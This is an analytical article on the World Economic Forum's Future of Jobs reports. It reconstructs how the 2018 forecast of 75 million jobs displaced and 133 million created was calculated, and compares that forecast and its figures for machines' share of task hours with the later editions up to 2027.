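# The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs Report 2018: 75 million jobs displaced, 133 million created by 2022

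## The 2018 survey and the change from a forecast loss to a forecast gain

The World Economic Forum is a membership organisation of mostly large companies, headquartered near Geneva and best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. In January 2016 it began the Future of Jobs Report series, for which it asks employers how they expect their workforces to change over the next few years. Further editions followed in 2018 and 2020, and the 2023 report was the fourth, according to the Forum's *Our insights and tools*. The Forum then published *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) and, on 3 December 2026, *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026).

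The second edition of the World Economic Forum's jobs report, *The Future of Jobs Report 2018* (2018), estimated that 75 million jobs might be displaced by 2022 while 133 million new ones emerged, a net gain of 58 million. Two years earlier, the Forum had forecast a net loss of about 5 million jobs. The employers surveyed for the 2018 report expected machines' share of hours worked on tasks to rise from 29% that year to 42% in 2022, and 54% of employees to need significant retraining by then. The two latest editions again forecast net gains, of 78 million jobs by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, and 89 million by 2032, according to Gibson's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026).

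### Whom the Forum asked, and what it asked them

The 2018 figures start from an online questionnaire for heads of human resources, chief executives and other senior managers. The World Economic Forum received 313 responses from companies in 12 industries that together employ 15.1 million people. It published separate results for 20 economies that together produce about 70% of world GDP. The Forum dates the survey to the first half of 2018 in the introduction and to November 2017 through July 2018 in the method appendix, which makes little difference to a forecast that runs to 2022.

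Most of the companies were large, though fewer than one might expect from a survey of "some of the world's largest employers". Some 23% had more than 50,000 employees, 24% had 10,000 to 50,000, 11% had 5,000 to 10,000, and 19% had 1,000 to 5,000. The remaining 23% had fewer than 1,000, and about half of those had no more than 100. The smaller companies have little effect on totals of employees but more on findings such as "half of companies expect", where a firm of 80 people presumably counts as much as one of 80,000.

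The Forum recruited companies through its own membership and regional partner organisations. It asked the partners to approach a cross-section of leading companies in each country, including some of the top 100 by staff or revenue. The respondents were companies that the Forum could reach and that were willing to answer, so they were far from a random sample. The method appendix does not include the number of companies that declined.

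The survey deliberately excluded small and medium-sized firms and the informal sector, which is work outside registered and regulated employment and is widespread in developing countries. The Forum acknowledged that large multinationals directly employ only a minority of the world's more than three billion workers, but said it studied them because they set the pace for suppliers and other local firms. It also conceded that a survey with more weight on health, care and education might have found more job growth.

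The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, employers named the trends and technologies they expected to affect their business, the barriers to adopting those technologies, and the resulting changes to their workforce. In the second, which is the source of the job forecast, they listed the jobs for which they expected stable, falling or rising demand. They also estimated the make-up of their workforce at the time of the survey and in 2022, and the division of working hours between people and machines. The third part covered training and other ways to close skills gaps.

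In this survey, a job role is an occupation as an employer would list it, such as data analyst or bank teller. Each role involves many tasks, which the Forum defines as actions that turn inputs into something of value. A skill is a capability needed to complete a task. To list roles, tasks and skills, the Forum drew on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 974 occupations.

The Forum classifies roles by how employers expect demand for them to change. Employers expect demand to rise for new roles and fall for redundant ones, and they expect stable roles to keep roughly the same share of the workforce. The labels are a little misleading, because a new role need not be a new occupation. General and operations managers appear among the Forum's examples of stable, new and redundant roles, since demand for them may rise in one industry and fall in another. Similarly, a displaced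 job is one that employers expect to disappear from a redundant role, but its holder may retire or move to another post in the same company.

### The 2016 forecast

For the first edition, *The Future of Jobs* (2016), the World Economic Forum targeted 2,450 companies, chiefly the 100 largest employers in each industry and the 50 largest in each country. In the first half of 2015, 371 of them responded, about 15%, with 13.5 million employees in nine industries. The survey covered 15 economies, two of which were groups of countries, one in South-East Asia and one in the Gulf. The report forecast that these economies would lose 7.1 million jobs and gain 2 million between 2015 and 2020, with two thirds of the losses in office and administrative work. The Forum's press release for that edition, *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), puts the gain at 2.1 million and forecasts a net gain in jobs in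 only five of the 15 economies.

The calculation can be reconstructed from the Forum's own tables and method appendix. Employers estimated how employment would change in particular occupations. The Forum averaged these estimates within each of O*NET's broad job families, giving more weight to occupations that employers mentioned more often, on the assumption that such occupations also employ more people. It then multiplied each family's growth rate by the number of people who work in that family across the economies it covered:

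change in jobs = growth rate of the job family × workers in the job family

Most of the forecast net loss comes from a pessimistic estimate for one very large group, office and administrative workers. The rate for these roles was −4.91%, which for a workforce of 96.9 million means a loss of 4.76 million jobs. Manufacturing and production roles, with a rate of −1.63% and a workforce of 98.7 million, were expected to lose 1.61 million. Computer and mathematical roles had a rate of +3.21% but only 12.6 million workers, so they were expected to add 405,000 jobs.

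This total is fragile, partly because it seems to leave out China. The Forum put the workforce of the 15 economies at 1.86 billion, including 770 million in China, and said it had no comparable occupational data for China. The job families in its table add up to about 1.08 billion workers, which is close to the total without China. Seven of the 19 families also have no forecast, so they contribute nothing to the result. They include farming, transport, hospitality, healthcare and personal care, and account for 562 million workers, more than half of the workforce outside China. The Forum saw reasons to expect growth in at least two of them, personal care and transport.

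The method appendix also leaves it unclear whether the Forum's rates are annual or cover five years. The Forum describes them as the mean rates at which employment would change if it changed steadily from 2015 to 2020, which is how annual rates are normally described, but the published job totals result from applying each rate only once. If the rates are annual, the reported loss of 7.1 million jobs covers a single year, and compounding over five years would give roughly 33 million jobs lost and 10 million gained. If they are five-year rates, the totals are right and the description is wrong.

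The Forum did not put much weight on the total. It wrote in the appendix that it had calculated absolute numbers only as an illustration, to keep attention on how job families compared with one another, and that it hoped its data would be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong".

### Did employers change their minds?

The World Economic Forum explained the change from a forecast loss to a forecast gain in *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* (2018), its press release for the report's second edition. It said the outlook for job creation was much more positive than in 2016 because businesses now understood the opportunities offered by technology much better.

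Employers were mostly optimistic in 2016, which counts against this reading. In the first edition of the World Economic Forum's report, employers in eight of the nine industries expected employment to grow, healthcare being the exception, and the preface describes the outlook for most industries as "modestly positive". Employers also expected technological change overall to raise employment by 2.02%. The net loss appeared only when the Forum applied the growth rates to national workforces, in which office staff outnumber computing staff by almost eight to one.

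Artificial intelligence is the example that best supports the Forum's explanation. In 2016 employers expected it to reduce employment by 1.56%. In 2018 employers ranked it among the four technologies most likely to help their business grow. But a business can grow without hiring, and the same employers also listed advances in artificial intelligence among the ten trends most likely to hurt growth.

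Other answers from 2018 fit the explanation poorly. Half of the companies in the World Economic Forum's second survey expected automation to shrink their full-time workforce to some extent, while 28% expected it to expand their workforce. In financial services, 51% of companies named a failure to understand the opportunities as a barrier to adopting new technology. That share may have been even higher in 2015, but checking this would require asking the same companies the same question twice, and the Forum presents no such comparison.

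The alternative is that the Forum measured something different the second time. The two editions compare as follows.

| | 2016 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 371 | 313 |
| Their employees | 13.5 million | 15.1 million |
| Industries and economies | 9 and 15 | 12 and 20 |
| Forecast period | 2015–2020 | 2018–2022 |
| What employers estimated | Growth or decline of particular occupations | Shares of their workforce in new, stable and redundant roles |
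| Workers to whom the Forum applied the answers | National workforces by job family, apparently without China | Non-agricultural workers in large firms |
| Jobs lost | 7.1 million | 75 million |
| Jobs created | 2 million | 133 million |

The sample is probably the least important of these differences. The mix of company sizes was similar, with about 65% of the companies in 2016 and 58% in 2018 having more than 5,000 employees. The mix of industries did shift, but that should have made the forecast worse, if anything. Information and communication technology, the most optimistic industry in 2016, fell from 18% of the employees covered to 5%. The companies that answered in 2018 could still have happened to be more hopeful.

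The change of question matters much more. In 2016 the Forum averaged the forecasts within each job family before counting losses and gains. If employers expected to need fewer of one kind of clerk and more of another, the two changes offset each other, and only the family's net decline entered the 7.1 million. In 2018 employers sorted their workforce role by role into growing and shrinking groups, so the count included both changes, one as displacement and the other as creation. This raises both totals regardless of what employers believe about technology.

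The Forum apparently extrapolated to only slightly more workers in 2018 than in 2016, so population size does not seem to explain the larger totals. In the surveyed companies, employers' answers implied a loss of 984,000 jobs, or 6.5% of the total. For 6.5% to equal 75 million, the Forum must have applied it to about 1.15 billion workers, compared with 1.08 billion in the 2016 table. (The Forum describes these workers as those of large firms worldwide in the report, and as those of large firms in the 20 economies in the press release.) But the kind of worker changed, because the Forum applied the 2016 rates to whole national workforces, including all their office clerks and factory workers, whereas the 2018 proportions reflect the mix of roles inside the surveyed companies. Since the 2016 employers were already optimistic about their own industries, this change alone could have turned the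 forecast loss into a gain.

The two totals are therefore not comparable. Forecast displacement in the 2018 report is more than ten times the 2016 figure, and the rates differ by about as much (6.5% of jobs against 0.7%). Nobody has suggested that employers became ten times more worried about job losses over the same three years in which they supposedly grew more confident. Reading the 2016 rates as annual would reduce the gap in displacement to a little over two to one, but it would also increase the 2016 net loss to some 23 million jobs and make the change to a net gain even harder to explain. The Forum's explanation may be partly true of artificial intelligence, but it is unsupported as the reason the forecast changed from a loss to a gain. The change of method is the more likely cause.

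The Forum's press releases showed little of this. The January 2016 release had a headline about five million jobs and opened with a net loss. The September 2018 headline had a "Robot Revolution" creating 58 million net new jobs, although the report also credited growing middle classes and demographic change with part of the growth. The 2018 release called the earlier work "a similar study" and did not mention the new method. It also left out the report's statement that the 75 and 133 million were one set from a range of estimates, and its advice to treat them with caution.

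## How the 75 million and 133 million were calculated, and what happened by 2022

The calculation starts from how employers classified their own workforces. In 2018, the companies surveyed by the World Economic Forum had 31% of their employees in redundant roles, 16% in new roles and 48% in stable roles, with 5% outside these groups. For 2022, they expected 21% in redundant roles, 27% in new roles and 48% in stable roles, with 4% outside these groups. The Forum wrote that the 10% decline in some jobs would be "fully counter-balanced" by 11% growth in others.

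For its sample of 15.1 million workers, the Forum calculated that 0.98 million jobs would be lost and 1.74 million gained, or 77% more gained than lost. It then extrapolated these figures to 75 million and 133 million, which are in the same proportion.

The shares alone cannot produce a surplus like this. They always add up to 100%, so when one group's share rises the others must fall by the same amount, whether the workforce as a whole is growing or shrinking. To get from shares to a net gain, one has to assume something about the size of the workforce in 2022. Take a company of 100 people, divided as in the survey:

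| Group of roles | Share in 2018 | Share in 2022 | Change in jobs if the company stays at 100 people | Change in jobs if it grows to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 31% | 21% | −10 | −8 |
| New | 16% | 27% | +11 | +14 |
| Stable | 48% | 48% | 0 | +5 |
| Other | 5% | 4% | −1 | −1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 | +10 |

If its workforce stays the same size, the company gains no jobs overall. If the workforce grows by a tenth, the same shares give 8 jobs lost and 14 created, close to the Forum's ratio of 75 to 133.

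### Working backwards from the endnote

The World Economic Forum described its assumption in an endnote. It took estimates of non-agricultural employment in 2018, and projections for 2022, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. It then used figures from the World Bank, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Eurostat to estimate how many of these workers large businesses employed, assuming that the large-business share would stay the same from 2018 to 2022. Finally, it applied the employers' shares to the large-business total for each year. The endnote doesn't give the ILO totals, the large-business share, or the size at which a business counts as large.

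The missing workforce can still be reconstructed, since two unknowns need only two equations:

31% of the 2018 workforce − 21% of the 2022 workforce = 75 million

27% of the 2022 workforce − 16% of the 2018 workforce = 133 million

The solution is about 0.96 billion workers in 2018 and 1.06 billion in 2022, an increase of roughly 10%. Because these figures are reconstructed from rounded percentages, the actual growth could be anywhere between 6% and 15%. But the calculation must include growth of about this size if the Forum followed the method it described.

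In that case, most of the 58 million comes from the ILO's projection and little from employers. With a workforce fixed at 0.96 billion, the same shares would have given about 96 million jobs lost and 106 million created, a surplus of just under 10 million that the shrinking "other" group would have offset. The remaining 48 million or so reflect the expectation that more people would be working outside agriculture in 2022 than in 2018, for whatever reason. That would leave even less of the change since 2016 to attribute to businesses' better understanding of the opportunities of technology, which was the Forum's explanation.

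The reconstruction does not fit the sample totals. The 0.98 million jobs lost are 6.5% of the surveyed workforce, and the 1.74 million gained are 11.5%. The published shares produce the first figure only if the companies grow by about 17%, and the second only if they grow by about 2%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because even allowing for it, the losses imply growth of at least 11% and the gains imply growth of at most 6%.

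So the Forum must have used different shares from those it published, a number of workers other than the full 15.1 million, or both. Perhaps the published shares count every company equally while the job totals give large employers more weight, or some companies skipped the question. The published shares and 10% growth would reproduce both sample totals if only 12.6 million workers were included.

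A simpler possibility is that the Forum scaled up the sample totals to a workforce of about 1.15 billion, which works for both the gains and the losses. The ratio of gains to losses is the same in the sample and the extrapolation, which fits this explanation well, but it would also be the same if the Forum had applied one growth rate to both. The report does not contain enough information to decide between these explanations or to establish which assumption or weighting produced the 58 million. Because the Forum published only one set from its range of estimates, readers cannot tell whether 58 million was near the middle of the range or at one end.

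### How many people work for large firms?

Both versions put the workforce behind the forecast at around a billion people. By comparison, total employment in 2016 was about 3.2 billion. This total is implied by UN News' *Global unemployment passes 200 million in 2017, UN labour agency reports* (2017), according to which private enterprises employed 2.8 billion people that year, 87% of all employment.

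Raddic (2020), the head of the ILO's small-enterprise unit, wrote in *Small matters* that the self-employed and businesses with fewer than 50 people account for 70% of employment. The figure comes from household and labour force surveys in 99 countries, which, unlike company registers, also cover informal work. The remaining 30% is in employers with 50 people or more. Thirty percent of 3.2 billion is about 0.97 billion, close to the 0.96 billion that the Forum's endnote seems to imply.

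The match is only approximate. None of the 99 countries is in North America, and the small units' share is lower in rich countries, at 58% according to BusinessMirror's *Small Matters* (2019), so the worldwide share of larger employers is probably somewhat above 30%. The ILO also counted public services and agriculture. Agriculture should make little difference because, as Raddic noted, the self-employed dominate it, so the Forum's exclusion of it removes few workers in large firms.

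The comparison shows that a billion workers is plausible only if "large" companies are those with around 50 or more employees. The ILO calls this group "medium-sized and large", and a stricter definition would cover fewer workers. But more than three quarters of the companies in the Forum's survey had over 1,000 employees. The Forum seems to have applied the plans of very big companies to many firms with a few hundred employees or fewer, whose plans may have been quite different.

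The comparison also makes it more likely that the forecast covers large firms worldwide, as in the report, than only those in 20 economies, as in the World Economic Forum's press release. The 15 economies of the 2016 edition, which like the 20 of 2018 included China and much of South-East Asia, had 1.86 billion workers. If the 20 economies had a similar number, large firms would have to employ more than half of all workers there, farmers included, to reach a workforce of a billion. That is hard to reconcile with the ILO's 30%.

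The forecast leaves out roughly two thirds of the world's workers. The Forum gave this as a reason to treat its estimates with caution.

### Employment in 2022

A forecast net gain can in principle be checked against employment statistics, because the change in employment over a period equals the jobs created minus the jobs lost. The same check cannot test the two gross figures, because losing 75 million jobs and creating 133 million gives the same net gain of 58 million as losing 5 million and creating 63 million. Testing the 75 million figure would require tracking employment in each redundant role inside large firms and separating jobs that disappeared from jobs whose holders left and were replaced.

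The net gain of 58 million jobs covers only new and redundant roles. If the Forum followed its endnote, it also assumed that stable roles would keep a 48% share of a growing workforce, which would add about 48 million jobs that neither headline number includes. Total employment in large firms should then have grown by about 100 million.

World employment figures are too imprecise to show whether the forecast net gain of 58 million jobs in large firms occurred. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) gives a total of 3.3 billion workers in formal or informal employment, compared with about 3.2 billion in 2016. That increase is large enough to include the forecast gain, but both figures are rounded, and rounding error alone could exceed 58 million. They also include farmers, street vendors and everyone else whom the 2018 forecast excluded. At most, they are evidence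 against a large net loss of jobs worldwide.

The picture by industry is less favourable to the forecast. In the same edition the World Economic Forum identified five sectors in which employment still lagged behind 2019 levels:

- accommodation, food and leisure
- manufacturing
- retail and wholesale of consumer goods
- supply chain and transport
- media, entertainment and sports

Four of these overlap with the consumer, automotive and transport, and travel industries of the 2018 survey, which together employed 46% of the workers it covered. The sample totals implied net job growth of about 5% across all surveyed companies by 2022. With nearly half of the workers in industries that had not recovered, the other industries would have had to grow very fast to reach that figure. Large employers may have done better than their sectors, and the industry groups do not match exactly, but this is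 still evidence against the forecast.

The main reason for the shortfall is presumably the pandemic, which no employer could have foreseen in 2018. The Future of Jobs Report 2020 used US data from the research institute of ADP, a payroll company. Between February and May 2020, 25% of the workers in the data quit or lost their jobs, and 82% of that group dropped out of employment. About one worker in five was therefore out of work within three months, whereas the companies surveyed for the 2018 report had expected to lose 6.5% of their jobs to declining demand over four years. Many of the jobs lost in 2020 came back, but disturbances of this size would make any effect of new technology on total employment, positive or negative, very hard to see.

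The forecast does not isolate the effect of technology either. The 2018 report's key findings attribute the 75 million displaced jobs to "a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines", while its main text attributes the same number to the wider trends employers had described. The main text is closer to what the World Economic Forum had asked. Employers estimated what share of their workforce would be in each group of roles, and a role can shrink because of weak sales or a move abroad as well as because of software. Even with perfect employment data for 2022, it would therefore be impossible to tell how many jobs machines had displaced.

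### Can employers predict their own workforce?

Comparing the surveyed companies' 2022 payrolls with their 2018 predictions, role by role, would test the forecast directly. Nobody outside the Forum can do this, because it published the companies' answers only as averages for industries and countries.

The next survey allows a rougher check. In 2018, employers estimated that new roles made up 16% of their workforce and expected that share to reach 27% by 2022. In the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020), they put it at 7.8%. Employers also expected redundant roles to fall from 31% in 2018 to 21% by 2022, but the 2020 survey already put them at 15.4%.

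A different group of companies probably sorted its jobs differently. That is far more likely than new roles having halved in two years, when they should have been growing quickly, and redundant roles having declined much faster than anyone expected. No fixed boundary separates a stable role from one with slightly rising demand, and the 2018 survey put several occupations in more than one group. But if the starting point can move by 8 or 16 percentage points between surveys, a forecast change of 10 or 11 points is unreliable, and the number of jobs derived from it is even less certain.

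### Job totals in the later editions

The Forum has published four more sets of totals since 2018. They differ in sign as well as in size.

| Edition | Forecast period | Jobs created (millions) | Jobs displaced (millions) | Net change (millions) | Workers behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2018–2022 | 133 | 75 | +58 | About 1 to 1.15 billion (reconstructed) |
| 2020 | 2020–2025 | 97 | 85 | +12 | About 1.5 billion (reconstructed) |
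| 2023 | 2023–2027 | 69 | 83 | −14 | 673 million |
| 2025 | 2025–2030 | 170 | 92 | +78 | 1.18 billion |
| 2027 | 2027–2032 | 217 | 128 | +89 | About 1.5 billion (implied by the net gain of 6%) |

The 2020 edition has the same puzzle as the 2018 one, but more pronounced. Employers expected the share of the workforce in redundant roles to fall by 6.4 percentage points by 2025 and the share in new roles to rise by only 5.7, which would mean a net loss of jobs if the workforce stayed the same size. Yet the World Economic Forum estimated that 85 million jobs would be displaced and 97 million created. Applied to these figures, the two equations from 2018 give a workforce of 1.47 billion that grows by about 7% in five years. If the Forum used the same method again, the assumed growth of the workforce turned a net loss into a net gain, instead of just enlarging one.

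In 2023 the World Economic Forum changed its method. It multiplied the growth that employers expected in each role by the number of people in that role, using ILO data for the countries that had them. This was much closer to its 2016 method, and the result was again a net loss, of 14 million jobs, or 2% of the workers covered. Much of the loss was again in clerical work, with data entry clerks, secretaries, and bookkeeping and payroll clerks making up more than half of the jobs the Forum expected to disappear. The estimate covered only about a fifth of the world's 3.3 billion workers, and the Forum described it as highly uncertain.

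Counting role by role does not always produce a loss. The World Economic Forum also worked role by role in 2025 and reached a net gain of 78 million jobs. WORKTECH Academy's *Jobs market set for major disruption says World Economic Forum* gives the totals as 170 million jobs created and 92 million lost. Both totals have risen since 2023 partly because they are based on a larger workforce, 1.18 billion employees instead of 673 million. The ILO has no occupational data for China, so the Forum scaled up its figures on the assumption that China's jobs are distributed like those elsewhere. The figures still exclude small firms and informal work.

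The latest edition, from December 2026, draws on more than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers. They expect 217 million jobs to be created and 128 million displaced by 2032. The World Economic Forum now breaks these changes down by cause, which it did not do in 2018. Growing working-age populations have the largest net effect of any single trend, adding 11.2 million jobs, and climate and energy trends together add 10.1 million. Artificial intelligence creates and displaces more jobs than any other trend, but its net effect is a gain of 0.4 million.

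The two sides of that figure are about 19 million jobs created and 18 million displaced, according to CFi.CN's *WEF报告：AI虽剧烈颠覆就业 2032年仍将净增8900万岗位* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. That makes AI responsible for about 9% of the expected job creation and 14% of the displacement. Euronews' *WEF projects 89 million more jobs by 2032 despite AI disruption* (2026) described AI's net effect as close to zero. The headline of *AI to create 217 million jobs, displace 128 million workers by 2032* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, attributed all the new and displaced jobs to AI, much as the Forum's own 2018 headline had credited 58 million jobs to a robot revolution.

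## Machines' share of working hours: forecast and outcome

According to the World Economic Forum, employers estimated that machines accounted for an average of 29% of the hours worked on tasks across the 12 industries in 2018, and people for the rest. They expected machines' share to reach 42% in 2022. These estimates concern only technology, whereas the job totals also reflect other factors.

The 2018 report paraphrases the question without printing it, but its user's guide explains how to read the answers. A 75% share for people and 25% for machines means that in each hour spent on a task, people work for 45 minutes and machines for 15. Employers judged broad categories of task such as "administering", not individual procedures like checking an invoice.

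The definition is hard to apply because it leaves unclear how to measure a machine's contribution. If software calculates in one second a payroll that used to take a clerk a day, its contribution could be the second it runs or the day of work it replaces. Measured by running time, the contribution would shrink further if the company bought a faster computer. The guide's example of 45 and 15 minutes suggests running time. But according to the same guide, machines' share can rise purely because machines become more productive, which makes more sense if the measure is the work they replace. Employers presumably decided for themselves which measure to use.

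Machines' share of task hours measures how much of the work machines do. This differs from the share of jobs automated, since machines can do 29% of the work in an office where everyone still has a job. It also differs from the share of work that machines could technically do. The World Economic Forum cited an estimate by the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, that existing technology could automate at least 30% of the tasks in nearly two thirds of job roles, but more than 70% of the tasks in only about a quarter. The share of companies adopting a technology is a third, separate measure. In the survey, 73% of companies thought they were likely to adopt machine learning by 2022, and a company counts towards that figure even if it uses machine learning for a single sales forecast.

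### Where the 2025 forecast came from

The best-known version of the forecast, that machines would perform "more than half of all current workplace tasks" by 2025, comes from the World Economic Forum's press release. News reports gave the figure as 52%. The report's main text has no forecast for 2025, and its industry profiles compare 2018 only with 2022.

The Forum didn't explain the 2025 figure in its press release, but it matches a straight-line extension of the forecast rise from 2018 to 2022. That rise is 13 percentage points in four years, or 3.25 points a year, and three more years at that rate would take machines' share from 42% to 51.75%. If the Forum calculated it this way, the 2025 forecast contains no information beyond what employers had said about 2022.

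### The nine kinds of task

Employers gave separate estimates for nine kinds of task. The last column is the increase relative to the 2018 share.

| Task | Machines' share, 2018 | Forecast for 2022 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and data processing | 47% | 62% | 32% |
| Looking for and receiving job-related information | 36% | 55% | 53% |
| Performing complex and technical activities | 34% | 46% | 35% |
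| Performing physical and manual work | 31% | 44% | 42% |
| Identifying and evaluating job-relevant information | 29% | 46% | 59% |
| Administering | 28% | 44% | 57% |
| Communicating and interacting | 23% | 31% | 35% |
| Coordinating, developing, managing and advising | 19% | 29% | 53% |
| Reasoning and decision-making | 19% | 28% | 47% |

In 2018 machines did less than half of the work in every category. Employers expected that by 2022 machines would do more than half of the work in two categories, data processing and searching for information.

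The simple averages of the nine rows are 29.6% and 42.8%, close to the headline figures of 29% and 42%, so the headline may not be a share of all working hours. To calculate a true share, the Forum would have had to weight each task by the time people spend on it, which varies a lot. For example, workers in professional services spend most of their time communicating, while those in mining spend most of theirs on physical work. A weighted average could happen to give the same result, but the report does not contain the weights.

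The table is also inconsistent with the World Economic Forum's statement that machines would increase their contribution to specific tasks by 57% on average. The nine relative increases average 46%, and only two reach 57%. Even allowing for rounding in the published shares, the average could be at most about 50%.

The Forum may have averaged the increases of individual companies or industries instead. If one company's share goes from 10% to 20% and another's from 50% to 60%, their relative increases are 100% and 20%, which average 60%, but their combined share rises from 30% to 40%, an increase of 33%. This would explain why the figure is too high, but it is a guess. The key findings also differ from the table by a percentage point in several places, so the Forum may have used more than one version of the data.

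### When hours shift and jobs don't

Machines' share of working hours can rise without reducing the hours people work. The World Economic Forum made this point in the user's guide, warning that the percentages do not show the absolute number of hours. For example, people might do 71 of a company's 100 hours of work and machines the other 29. If the amount of work stays the same and machines' share rises to 42%, people's hours fall to 58, a drop of 18%. But if the work also grows to 122 hours, machines do 51 hours and people still do 71.

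The outcome therefore depends on whether the total amount of work grows by 22% in four years (about 5% a year). The surveyed employers must have expected more growth than that, because they also forecast net job growth of about 5%. If working hours per job stayed the same, total work would have had to grow by about 29% for both forecasts to come true.

In financial services, employers expected machines' share of administrative work to rise from 36% to 61%, and people's share to fall from 64% to 39%. If the total amount of work didn't change, people would spend 39% fewer hours on it. Their hours would stay the same only if banks and insurers needed 64% more administration, which is hard to imagine because customers don't buy administration for its own sake. The Forum expected lower demand for data entry clerks, secretaries and accounting staff as a result, and 56% of companies in the industry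 expected automation to reduce their workforce.

### The case for augmentation

The World Economic Forum nevertheless drew an optimistic conclusion from the survey. It recommended what it called an augmentation strategy, in which companies automate some tasks so that their employees can achieve more in the others. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Companies mostly automate single tasks and seldom whole jobs.
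2. Machines mostly take over routine tasks, which leaves people more time for work that they do better than machines.
3. New technology also creates work that nobody did before, such as piloting drones or monitoring patients remotely.
4. Companies use the time they save for this more valuable work instead of cutting staff.

The first step is plausible, but automating only part of each job can still reduce the number of jobs. If software takes over 30% of the work of each of ten clerks, it has not automated any clerk's whole job, but seven clerks can do the remaining work. The other three keep their jobs only if the company has other work for them.

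Employers expected machines' share of reasoning and decision-making to grow by almost half in four years, slightly faster than their share of the average task, though people would still do 72% of this work. The Forum's examples of successful augmentation are architects using design software, surgeons using robotic tools and researchers using search engines, all highly trained. It conceded that workers without the right skills might see their wages and job quality decline even if machines took over only some of their tasks.

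History supports the third step. The Forum cited the economist David Autor's view that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed, and other research that credited app development with more than 1.7 million jobs in the United States. But this evidence concerns whole economies over long periods, and is little evidence that a bank teller could become an app developer in four years.

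The fourth step is the weakest. Half of the companies expected automation to reduce their full-time workforce. To deal with changing skill needs, 81% said they were likely to automate the work and 72% said they were likely to retrain existing employees. Many companies evidently planned to do both, and a company can cut clerks while hiring analysts. Still, companies obviously benefit from saving on wages, and much of what the Forum wrote at this point is advice about what companies should do.

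The hours data cannot show whether companies were following that advice, because machines' share rises whether a machine helps an employee or replaces one. The Forum still labelled the charts of this split in its industry profiles "Augmentation of key job tasks". Self-service checkouts, which the Forum discussed in an endnote, fit that label poorly. Shoppers take over the scanning of groceries from cashiers, and no employer counts shoppers' time. Machines' share of the shop's recorded hours therefore rises, although the machine has neither helped a cashier nor done most of the scanning.

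In the conclusions of its 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum still treated the right balance between automation and augmentation as an open question. That balance may depend on the technology. According to *WEF Future of Jobs Report 2025 Highlights*, employers expected robots and autonomous systems to displace 4.8 million more jobs than they created by 2030, and AI and information processing to create 1.8 million more than they displaced.

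### What the later surveys found

Machines' share grew much more slowly than employers had expected in 2018.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29% | 42% in 2022 |
| 2020 | 33% | 47% in 2025 |
| 2023 | 34% | 42% in 2027 |
| 2025 | 22% of tasks mainly by technology, 30% by people and technology combined | 34% mainly by technology, 33% combined, in 2030 |

The 2023 edition is the closest check on the forecast for 2022. Employers surveyed for it put machines' share of working hours at 34% and expected 42% by 2027, Business Insider reported. The 2018 report had forecast a rise of 13 percentage points to 42% by 2022, but the share had risen by only 5 points. The Forum acknowledged in the 2023 edition that automation had progressed more slowly than respondents to its 2020 survey had expected.

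The forecast for 2025 is harder to check because the question changed. The 2025 edition sorted tasks into those done predominantly by people, predominantly by technology, or by a combination of both. Sand Technologies, a technology company that summarised the results, gives the shares as 47%, 22% and 30%. Tasks that people and machines share used to add something to the machines' total but now have their own category, so the difference between the earlier 34% and the 22% does not show that machines' share fell.

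Splitting the combined tasks evenly between people and machines puts machines' share at roughly 37%, which continues the slow rise in the earlier surveys. The share would exceed half only if one credited machines with nearly all of the combined work, which is not how most people understood "machines will do more tasks than humans". The 2025 forecast almost certainly failed too, though the miss can't be measured exactly because the survey question changed.

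Overoptimism is the most likely reason for the shortfall. In 2018 and again in 2020, employers expected machines' share to rise by 13 or 14 percentage points within four or five years, and both times the next figures fell well short. The 2018 forecast also implied very fast productivity growth. If machines had done 42% of the work instead of 29%, total work per hour of human work would have risen by 22%, a productivity gain of about 5% a year. The rise to 34% implies a gain of about 8% over the whole period, which is much closer to normal productivity growth.

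Each survey had different respondents, which could account for some of the shortfall. But a change of companies should raise the results about as often as it lowers them, and both misses were in the same direction, though two misses are not many. The estimates of machines' current share also changed far less between editions than the shares of new and redundant roles did.

Vague measurement is harder to rule out. Companies don't record how many hours of work their software does, and "about a third" may be what a manager answers when machines do a fair amount of the work but less than half. People also stop noticing tools they are used to. In 2018 the Forum called design software and search engines "almost unremarkable". If employers left such tools out of their estimates, machines' true share was higher than 34% and may have grown faster. The 5-point difference between 2018 and 2023 could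 be mostly noise, but even a crude measure should have shown the forecast rise of 13 points.

### The pace since 2022

The slow progress up to 2022 is a poor guide to the present. The 2023 edition came out about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its 34% can hardly include much use of generative AI. By the 2025 edition, employers expected the share of tasks done mainly by people to fall from 47% to 33% in five years. In the 2027 edition, according to Gibson, employers anticipate AI deployment in 79% of roles and productivity gains from it in more than half. These are shares of roles, not hours, and a role counts even if AI does only a small part of its work.

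The results so far are more modest than the plans. Muhammad Sohail, a lecturer at Vilnius University of Applied Sciences, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Beyond the AI pilot* (2026) that companies' adoption of AI had surged while labour productivity remained largely flat outside a few specialised sectors. If machines had taken over a large share of working hours at most companies, output per hour of human work should have risen noticeably, unless employees were spending the time they saved on checking the machines' work.

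## Growing roles, shrinking roles and the need for retraining

The World Economic Forum listed 21 new, 21 stable and 21 redundant roles in a table and estimated how many employees would need training by 2022. The table and estimate indicate which workers employers expected to benefit or lose out, information missing from the job totals and hours data.

### The lists of roles

The new roles include data analysts and scientists, AI and machine learning specialists, software developers, information security analysts, and e-commerce and social media specialists. A few, such as "new technology specialists" and "innovation professionals", are too vague to count. Blockchain specialists appear in the report's text but not in the table.

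Data entry clerks top the list of redundant roles, followed by bookkeeping and payroll clerks and by secretaries. Accountants, cashiers, telemarketers, bank tellers, car and van drivers, and finally lawyers appear further down. The Forum described the redundant roles as routine, middle-skilled office work, which fits clerks and tellers but hardly fits lawyers, auditors or financial analysts.

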